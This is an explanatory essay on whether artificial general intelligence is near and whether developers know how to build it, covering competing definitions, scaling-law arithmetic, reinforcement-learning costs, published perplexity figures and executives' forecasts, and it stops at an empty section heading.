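# Is AGI close, and do its developers know how to build it?

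## What is claimed and what the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player and can do nothing else. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. For years only a small group of researchers used the term, and most of their field did not take them seriously. AGI is now the stated goal of several of the largest AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had perhaps arrived or was imminent with the release of its model Astra, as George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

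Statements about progress toward AGI often combine two claims, neither of which implies the other. The timing claim is that AGI will arrive within a few years or has already arrived. The method claim is that developers know which technical tasks remain before AGI and how to do them.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, predicts when AGI will arrive without having a full method for building it. He expects it in five to ten years, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, which reports on an interview he gave to the newsletter Big Technology in early 2026. In that interview he also said that a technique by which a model would change as it learns about its user "has not been cracked yet". Presumably he expects someone to solve this in time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did the reverse in *Reflections*, writing in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how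 to build AGI but giving no date. A developer that knew how to build AGI could still have to wait for chips, electricity or money.

The two claims therefore need different evidence. Rapidly rising test scores support the claim that AGI is close, but they are weak evidence that anyone knows what is still missing. Working remedies for every known weakness would support the claim that developers know how to build AGI, but would leave the date open, since the remedies might take a decade to fund.

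### How developers make a present system

The systems in dispute are built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn a passage of text into a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. In the first training stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the network, which predicts each fragment from those before it. After each batch, they adjust the weights to raise the probability of the fragments that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the fragment at position t. For a single fragment, this penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct fragment a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred.

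Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser explains, even though the task looks narrow. For that reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, regards language as a gateway to general ability.

After pretraining, a network can continue text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job. Developers change this with further training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries a task, the attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Human raters can supply the score, or a computer can, by running tests on a program or checking a proof line by line. A score that a computer can check this way is called a verifiable reward. Because each one costs little, developers can compute millions of them, which suits mathematics and programming.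 Nobody has an equally inexpensive way to check whether a novel is good or a business decision is sound.

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still use more computation on some questions than on others, by writing out many intermediate steps before it answers or by making several attempts and choosing among them. The extra computation often improves the answer but doesn't change the weights, so what the model works out in one session is lost to later sessions unless something outside the model stores it.

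A harness is the software around a model. It supplies tools such as a web browser, keeps files that serve as memory, and selects the text the model sees (its context). It may also start more copies of the model and divide the work among them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and because it may not be possible to separate the model from the harness. They concede that how intelligent a model appears then depends on what its developers built around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A claim that a model has reached AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

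### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition usefully points to something measurable. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. They add that testing for economic value seems to require putting the system to work, and law or custom can hold back a machine that is technically able to do the job. The charter leaves it unclear whether manual labour counts. Morris and colleagues think it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI's more recent statement of purpose, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps AGI as the mission but does not define it.

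Morris and colleagues' own proposal, "Levels of AGI", separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. The term "AGI" combines the two. An Emerging system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. The percentiles count only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman and narrow. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The proposal rates autonomy on a separate scale, so a system can count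 as an AGI even if a human directs everything it does, which the charter's wording rules out.

The framework does not specify which tasks belong in the test or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, credits the framework with treating generality explicitly. The study also points out that there is no set procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the result.

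Legg, who co-wrote the framework, has a simpler bar that he calls minimal AGI. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defined it as a machine that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argued that a lower bar would admit systems that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, while a much higher one would exclude many people. His test has two phases. The system first attempts a large battery of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. A team with full access to the system's internals then spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team finds none, the system has reached minimal AGI. Full AGI, in Legg's terms, covers everything human minds have achieved, including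 new physical theories and great symphonies.

Hassabis sets a similar standard for AGI, which he says must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". Big Technology had asked him about Altman, who had called the term under-defined and wished everyone could agree that the AGI milestone had already passed. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become a marketing term.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every" is stricter than the charter's "most", and none of the other definitions include a condition on price, which would exclude a machine that equalled the best surgeon at three times the cost.

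At the other extreme, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGIs, since they could take on an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had trained them for. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth without reliability is not enough, and class those models as Emerging. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire Internet to learn what it knows. He is objecting to how the models acquire their abilities, which most of the definitions above deliberately ignore.

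Another way to define AGI is to use psychologists' tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems in ten areas from a leading theory of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten faculties and propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. For specialised work such as programming, this standard is much lower than the one in "Levels of AGI", which would compare a system with the median programmer, because the median adult in such a sample cannot write software.

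Two imaginary systems show how far the verdicts can diverge. The average all-rounder performs like the median skilled practitioner on every cognitive task that people typically do, learns new tasks as people do, works without supervision, and costs more than the staff it would replace. The uneven expert outperforms nearly all specialists at most paid work, cheaply and on its own, but cannot reliably count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. (Legg mentioned that very weakness in 2025; whether current models still have it does not matter here.)

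| Definition | The average all-rounder | The uneven expert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | fails: equals practitioners, does not outperform them | passes |
| Competent AGI in the scheme of Morris and colleagues | passes | passes, if it is also competent at most unpaid cognitive tasks |
| Legg's minimal AGI | passes | fails: one ordinary task defeats it |
| Hassabis's "all" | fails: makes no great discoveries | fails |
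| HLMI | fails on quality and on price | fails: "every" admits no exceptions |

The charter requires more skill than Legg's minimal AGI but less breadth. Morris and colleagues match the charter to their Exceptional level and Legg's definition to the lower Competent level. Legg is stricter on breadth because he allows no ordinary failures, while the charter allows any number outside "most" work.

Differences in definition explain part of the disagreement about dates. Legg has said that people who give later dates than he does often mean something else by AGI, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen. His forecast and that of his colleague Hassabis, for example, are fairly close for full AGI, but seem several years apart if Legg's date for minimal AGI is used instead. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, according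 to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If minimal AGI did arrive in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years, counted from early 2026, gives a range of 2031 to 2036.

### Degrees of knowing how

The claim that developers know how to build AGI also needs unpacking, because "knowing how" comes in degrees. For any ability that current systems lack, developers may have reached one of four steps.

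1. They can name the gap. Someone can describe what the system fails to do and test for it.
2. A method exists. Someone has demonstrated a procedure that produces the missing ability, if only in a small system or on a limited set of cases.
3. They can predict the method's cost and yield, that is, how much data, computation and money will buy how much of the ability.
4. The method has worked at the scale needed, in a full-sized system and across the range of situations that people handle.

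*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes his list of gaps: reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a plan into parts, and those into smaller parts), long-term memory, and consistent performance across tasks. Listing these gaps doesn't show whether anyone can fill them.

It is easy to confuse naming a gap with having a method for closing it. One example is continual learning, the ability to keep learning lastingly from experience after release without losing earlier skills. Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that one might keep new information in a separate store, a sort of episodic memory, and over time train it back into the underlying model. He saw no fundamental obstacle. Within weeks of that, Hassabis, at the same company, said nobody had yet worked out a technique for changing the model over time. The two statements may be compatible, because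 Legg offered a plausible design, and a design becomes a method only when somebody has built it and shown that it works.

Pretraining is the best example of the third step. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their prediction errors, and use it to predict the error of a much larger model before training it. The usual curve has the form L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the prediction error (the average penalty described earlier), C is the computation used, and L₀, a and b are constants fitted to the small runs. The curve predicts only how well the model will guess text. Developers can predict that L will fall from 2.0 to 1.9 without knowing whether the model will be able to plan a month's work. Pretraining can therefore be at the third step for text prediction but at a lower step for any particular ability that developers want the model to have.

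Closing a gap is an engineering task once a method exists and its cost and yield are predictable. The work may be expensive and slow, but a manager can schedule it. It is a research problem with a clear goal if everyone would recognise success, but either no method exists or nobody can predict how much the existing one will deliver. Such a problem might be solved next month or remain unsolved for thirty years. A confident date for solving it is a bet on the researchers rather than a plan, though it may be a good bet.

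Some gaps may not be on anybody's list. These fall below the first step, and no one can count them. In Legg's second phase, a team spends a month or more looking for failures, which is in effect a search for these gaps. They are most likely where testing is limited, and Burnell and colleagues find large holes in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Altman expects more surprises, and expects behaviour to become harder to predict as the technology advances. He was writing about behaviours that emerge, not abilities that fail to emerge. Still, if developers cannot predict what their next system will do, they have little basis for promising that their list of its shortcomings is complete.

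The length of the list depends in turn on the definition of AGI. Hassabis's definition requires the ability to invent a successor to quantum theory, but Legg's minimal AGI does not, so a developer aiming for minimal AGI can leave that ability off the list. When Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he added "as we have traditionally understood it", which presumably refers to the charter's definition, based on "most economically valuable work". On that reading, his claim is narrower than it sounds. It could be true even if nobody knew how to make a machine that thinks like Einstein, but only if no open research problem stands between present systems and the ability to do most paid work.

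## The view that the method is known and mostly engineering remains

Altman's sentence of January 2025 is the best-known claim that developers know how to build AGI, but the post it appeared in does not describe the method. Near the start of the post, Altman wrote that there was "still so much we don't know". Later that month, after posts by OpenAI staff fed rumours that the company had already built AGI, he told enthusiasts to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since made the claim in more detail, naming particular tasks.

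### What the companies say is left to do

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the most direct version of this view in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published in April 2026. Brockman said the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". He put OpenAI 70 to 80% of the way there and expected the rest within a couple of years. The AGI he had in mind would be far better than people at some things and weak at others, but it could do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. This definition is closer to the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter than to Hassabis's "all".

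OpenAI had acted on this belief by shutting down its video generator, Sora, which belongs to a different technical line from the GPT models. It lacked the computing power to pursue both lines for its products. Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and called the choice a bet. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders believe what they say about the method, though they could be wrong.

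Brockman said the "super hard part", building a system smart enough to do the work, is finished, and the easier part is making it broadly useful. Current software frustrates people who can't program, so OpenAI must simplify it. The company also wants a single harness instead of several, models that can operate a desktop computer, good speech, and the login and record-keeping systems that businesses require. He said OpenAI had already closed one such gap. Its models did very well in programming contests but had no exposure to the messy code of a real company. Around the middle of 2025, a team began identifying what was missing, gathered data, and built training environments where the model had to handle interruptions and disorder. By April 2026, he said, OpenAI had caught up with its competitors.

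That is a real example of naming a gap and closing it in under a year. But greater intelligence does not always make a model more useful. In December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was smarter than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. This is one user's verdict, but it concerns usefulness, the part that Brockman had called easier.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a shorter list in November 2026, writing that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). A mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, and other mathematicians were still checking it. Wang's argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began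 solving the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Wang reasoned that these problems demand more intellectual ability than most engineers or businesspeople need in a working day, so a model that could solve them and still fail at office work must have lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical skill. Two years of work on those shortcomings then brought large advances in programming and cybersecurity.

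The argument assumes that a model that solves a problem people find hard has a general ability, which it could apply anywhere once it had the right information. There is some reason to doubt this, because Brockman said the same systems are superhuman at many tasks but still struggle with some very basic ones. If how hard a task is for people reliably predicted how hard it is for models, that combination should be rare.

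Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the most developed theory of why the method is known. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, interviewed him about it in February 2026. Amodei had written it down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which holds that clever new techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much:

- the amount of computation;
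- the amount of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
- the length of training;
- an objective, such as predicting text or reaching a goal, that goes on working as training grows;
- two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable in a very large network.

He told Patel that he had seen little since to contradict it.

Amodei's main historical evidence is the effect of broader training data. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of web pages and began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a statistical regression that nobody had taught it. He thinks the same thing is now happening with RL. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to programming, and are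 now adding many other tasks. On this view, they include a spreadsheet exercise to add variety to the training, and a general skill should emerge from that variety.

His target is a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can use any interface available to a person doing digital work. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. He did not think it had arrived, and said everyone in Washington would know if it had. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

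The same executives' latest statements are mostly about speed. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", and called for developers to slow down enough to keep it safe. In December, Altman told an Amazon conference that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe (Business Standard, 2026). These statements strengthen the executives' claim about timing, but the interviews are more informative about their claim about method, because they contain checkable tasks.

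### How far along each task is

The table places these tasks on the four steps described earlier: naming the gap (1), having a method (2), being able to predict its cost and yield (3), and having made it work at the scale needed (4). The placements are based on the executives' own statements.

| Task | Named by | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better text prediction through larger pretraining | Brockman, Amodei | 3 | Small training runs predict the error of large ones |
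| Skill at tasks with checkable answers | Brockman, Amodei | 3 | On the tasks companies have reported, scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training |
| Software around the model ("plumbing") | Brockman, Wang | 3 | Mostly ordinary software development |
| Reliable use of a desktop computer | Brockman, Amodei | 2 | By Amodei's recollection, scores on one test rose from 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, but he offered no estimate of what full reliability would cost |
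| Knowledge of particular fields and workplaces | Brockman, Wang | 2 | The approach worked in programming; other fields need their own data and exercises |
| Longer context | Amodei | 2 | Developers know how to extend it, but users report worse answers at great length |
| Work that is hard to grade | Brockman, Amodei | 2 | Models can grade against written criteria, less well for a poem than for a program |
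| Lasting learning on the job | Amodei | 1 | He described ideas, not results |

Wang's "experimentation" is left out here because the word could mean two things. It could mean that an AI system doing biology must wait for cells to grow, in which case the delay is in the laboratory and the method for building the AI is complete. It could also mean that developers must try many training methods to see which work, which is research.

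Most of the list looks like engineering or work with a good precedent, but hard-to-grade work and lasting learning do not. The companies' case depends on the bet that skill will spread from checkable tasks to hard-to-grade ones and that a model can do without lasting learning.

On the first, Amodei said that Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from tasks with verifiable rewards to tasks without them, which is why he was "almost certain" of a reliable path. Patel objected that if models really generalised, it should not matter so much which tasks a computer can check, since people improve at both kinds. Amodei conceded that transfer could be partial, so that models master everything checkable and much but not all of the rest. Brockman's approach is to widen the range of tasks developers can grade by giving an AI system a list of criteria and having it score the attempts. But training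 then reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. If the grader mistakes fluent business plans for sound ones, more training will make the plans more fluent without necessarily making them sounder.

The second bet concerns context. Patel asked when an AI system would match a video editor who has spent six months learning his tastes and his audience's. He had tried models on simpler jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rated their work about seven out of ten, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a model can pick up a great deal by reading. A context of a million tokens (words or fragments of words) holds as much as a person reads in days or weeks, and a model given a company's code already knows much of what a new programmer takes months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is itself a written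 record of the job, and few video editors leave such a record.

Amodei's remedy is a longer context, which he called an engineering problem. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache. In the standard design, this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a hundred million tokens need a hundred times the memory of one million, and the system must move all of that data quickly enough to answer. Doing this is expensive but well understood. It is less clear whether the model will use such a long record well. Patel pointed out that answers get worse as contexts grow, and that the usual context length had changed little in about two years. Amodei thought the cause might be that developers train models on shorter texts than the models later handle in use, in which case the solution is to train on longer texts.

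He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning, with "a good chance" of solving it in a year or two, and he thought AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. But a system could earn a great deal and still fall short of Legg's minimal AGI, which would need to be able to learn a job by doing it, as people typically can.

### The argument from scaling

The companies' confidence comes largely from the pretraining curve described earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a version of the curve that separates the two:

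L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the prediction error, or loss, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove. Researchers call the equation the Chinchilla formula, after the model the DeepMind team built to test it.

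Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must divide it between a larger network and more text. Minimising L while holding ND constant gives a best N that grows as C to the power b/(a+b), about 0.45, and a best D that grows as C to the power a/(a+b), about 0.55. With ten times the computation, the developer should therefore use about 2.8 times as many weights and 3.5 times as much text. Both penalties then shrink by the same factor:

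10^(−ab/(a+b)) = 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70

Training with ten times the computation, well divided between model size and data, removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives penalties of about 0.083 for limited size and 0.163 for limited data, and a total loss of 1.94. A run with ten times the computation would lower the loss to about 1.86.

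The ability to forecast results like this is rare in research, and it supports the claim that the method is known. By the same formula, however, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much computation, and cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times as much.

It is hard to infer abilities from a predicted loss, partly because the loss is an average over every token in the test text. Most tokens are easy, and the few that decide whether a proof works hardly affect the average. On long tasks, a small and steady improvement can also look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the model must get every one right, and errors are independent. At 97% reliability per step, the model finishes about 5% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. This is only an illustration, since real systems can sometimes notice and repair a mistake.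 The Chinchilla formula contains nothing about steps or jobs, so a developer can't use it to predict when a new ability will seem to arrive.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models (models after pretraining, before further training) from GPT-3.5 onward. Companies normally keep such figures secret. These come from an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed using them to set common limits on AI development. They are log-perplexities, another name for the average of −log p described earlier. Raising e to that number gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among at each token. The test text was a fixed, held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

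GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, a perplexity of 2.5. Pachocki reports in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the models became formidable at cybersecurity and mathematics as losses fell below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its systems for more than a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

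This is the best public evidence for the scaling argument because it ties one number, which developers know how to lower, to a long series of new abilities. Pachocki describes the rest of AI development as largely drawing out what pretraining has already put into the model. Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test set, reported a score of 0.819 for its own base model, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a second company has reached a similar level, although Microsoft was already familiar with OpenAI's work.

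The company knows how to make a better model but finds out only afterwards what the model is better at. Pachocki also writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular abilities would appear at particular scores, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70.

The middle of the series shows that perplexity does not fully measure general progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though almost three years separated them. In those years OpenAI's systems improved enormously, mostly through RL and longer reasoning. Pachocki agrees that written-out reasoning greatly increases a system's abilities without lowering its perplexity. From GPT-5.3 onward the score improved sharply again, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, with a smaller contribution from AI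 systems themselves.

Several problems of measurement remain. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect comparisons between earlier and later models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement; Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it's possible. He also points out that mathematical skill and perplexity could improve together without one causing the other, because nearly everything about these models improves over time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind said that a good (low) perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy.

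Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code either, the equivalent of E. Using the Chinchilla exponent, which may not hold for this data, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about ten times more computation if the floor is 0.4, and about 75 times more if it is 0.6. Outsiders therefore can't work out from the published scores how much effort the next step will take.

### Computation, power, data and money

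Progress with a known method still depends on the supply of inputs. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, examined whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, data, and the time signals need to pass through a very large network during training. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 had needed, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips would become limiting first. By the Chinchilla formula, a 10,000-fold increase in computation removes about three quarters of the reducible loss.

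Text is a tighter constraint than that conclusion suggests. Scaling up Chinchilla's mix of weights and text to 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take about 1,500 trillion tokens, and Epoch has estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text are usable. Developers would have to reuse text, add images and video, or have models generate training material. They already do all three, but they can't use a formula fitted to fresh human text to predict how well these substitutes will work at that scale. The text shortage is therefore one supply problem that could require more research.

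Money limits even a developer that is sure of its method. Amodei explained to Patel why Anthropic does not buy all the computation it can. The company's annualised revenue was around $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to commit now to computing costs on that scale. If revenue came to only $800 billion, or the growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. He said he was confident about the technology and less sure how fast customers would adopt it.

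Patel had suggested that such caution is hard to reconcile with a forecast of one to three years. Amodei's reply is consistent, and it means that we can't infer how confident he privately is from Anthropic's spending. The shortage of computation affects research as well as sales. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would not have enough even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems.

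### The cost of RL and of longer reasoning

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers only pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from RL and from letting models reason for longer before they answer, and Ord argues that these methods yield less improvement per unit of computation. One reason is that a model learns little from each attempt in RL. In pretraining it is corrected on every token, but in RL with a pass-or-fail score it may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive only that score, which carries at most one bit of information.

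In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. RL training needed about 10,000 times more computation to produce the same improvement as 100 times more computation at answer time. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pretraining, would take about a million times more RL. Longer reasoning needs less additional computation for the same gain, but developers pay for it with every answer, while they pay for training only once.

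Ord's account also explains why RL looked so cheap at first. If pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1, using ten times more RL raises the total from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the next raises it to 1,100. A developer can therefore make the first two increases for little money, but not the third.

Amodei's evidence is compatible with this. He told Patel that results in RL are log-linear, meaning that the score rises by a constant amount each time the developer multiplies the training by a constant factor. He thinks this shows that RL scales as dependably as pretraining. The log-linear pattern also means that each equal gain requires several times as much training as the last. The two men largely agree about the shape of the curve. They disagree about how much more training developers can afford and how much the further gains are worth.

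So far, the cost has not slowed measured progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and noted a smaller acceleration that year in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. These figures measure progress per year, whereas Ord's claim is about gains per unit of computation. Progress can accelerate even as each dollar buys less of it, if companies raise their spending fast enough.

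Brockman's argument bears more directly on Ord's. He says the effects of the training stages multiply, because a better base model makes fewer mistakes and so learns faster from the same amount of RL. A stronger base model could therefore improve Ord's exchange rate, which comes from one model family at one time. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI got little help from better base models, and RL was still in its inexpensive early phase. Since then RL has become a large expense, but OpenAI's base models have begun to improve quickly again. Whether that improvement continues will partly determine how much more RL can deliver at a price companies can afford.

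## The view that AGI is near but some discoveries are still needed

Demis Hassabis now gives almost the same date for AGI as OpenAI's Greg Brockman, but he thinks developers may still have to discover part of the method. Shane Legg, his co-founder at DeepMind, recently raised his estimate of the chance that AGI arrives early. Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, who both helped found OpenAI, also think more research is needed, and they expect AGI to take longer. The timelines all four give may therefore depend on discoveries that haven't been made yet.

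### What Hassabis thinks is missing

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", according to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, better long-term planning, and more efficient use of context. Amodei's remedy for the last is a longer context, but Hassabis would prefer a system that stores only what is important, as he says the brain does.

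He left open whether scaling up existing techniques might be enough, but said that if pushed he would bet on needing something new. By April he put the odds at 50/50, according to The AI Corner, a newsletter. He is sure that large models trained on broad data will be a key component of AGI, and unsure only whether they will be all of it.

Hassabis's list of gaps has changed little since January 2025. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that systems could plan over the short term but not the longer term, and that models able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes on elementary sums, according to Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026). That April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he called continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory "still unsolved". He had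 narrowed "reasoning" on his 2025 list to "long-term reasoning", presumably because models that write out their intermediate steps had filled part of the gap.

Hassabis does have a partial result on continual learning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, and a related program built on knowledge it already had. But he told Kantrowitz that games are much easier than the "messy real world" and that it remains to be seen whether the techniques will carry over. For an assistant that learns about its user, developers have so far identified the problem but not a method for solving it.

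### The Einstein test

Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the ability to invent new theories. To test for this ability, he has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before a great discovery, then seeing whether it can make the discovery itself. In the version in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the training material stops in 1911 and the system has to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. In the version in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the material stops in 1901 and the system has to reach Einstein's results of 1905, which include special relativity.

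The 1901 version is probably much harder. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which was his starting point for general relativity. A system trained up to 1901 would have the puzzling experiments and some of the mathematics, but neither of these ideas.

Researchers can already build models with such a cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Chinchilla was trained on about 26 times as much text, and Epoch estimates that more than 5,000 times as much usable public text exists today. Such models also write poorly. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical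 text did best when the researchers scored the probability each model assigned to the right answers, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers, which the Einstein test would require.

A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, since the system might lack inventiveness or might have been trained on too little text. A defender of the test could reply that Einstein read far less than 54 billion tokens, and that learning a lot from limited text is part of the ability being tested.

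Passing the test could also be misleading. A single misdated physics textbook in the training data could give away the answer. Luo and colleagues had to filter their material extensively by date, and they built a set of 2,344 historical events partly to check that their model's knowledge stopped at its cutoff date. A developer could also have the system generate a million candidate theories and ask a physicist who already knows relativity to pick out the right one. Einstein had no such help, so a fair test would need to limit the number of attempts and make the system choose among its own theories.

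Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a machine able to do all this would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have come up with such theories, which shows that the human brain's architecture allows it. His answer makes sense if AGI means matching everything any human brain has ever done, though almost every person would fail that standard.

### How Hassabis's dates have moved

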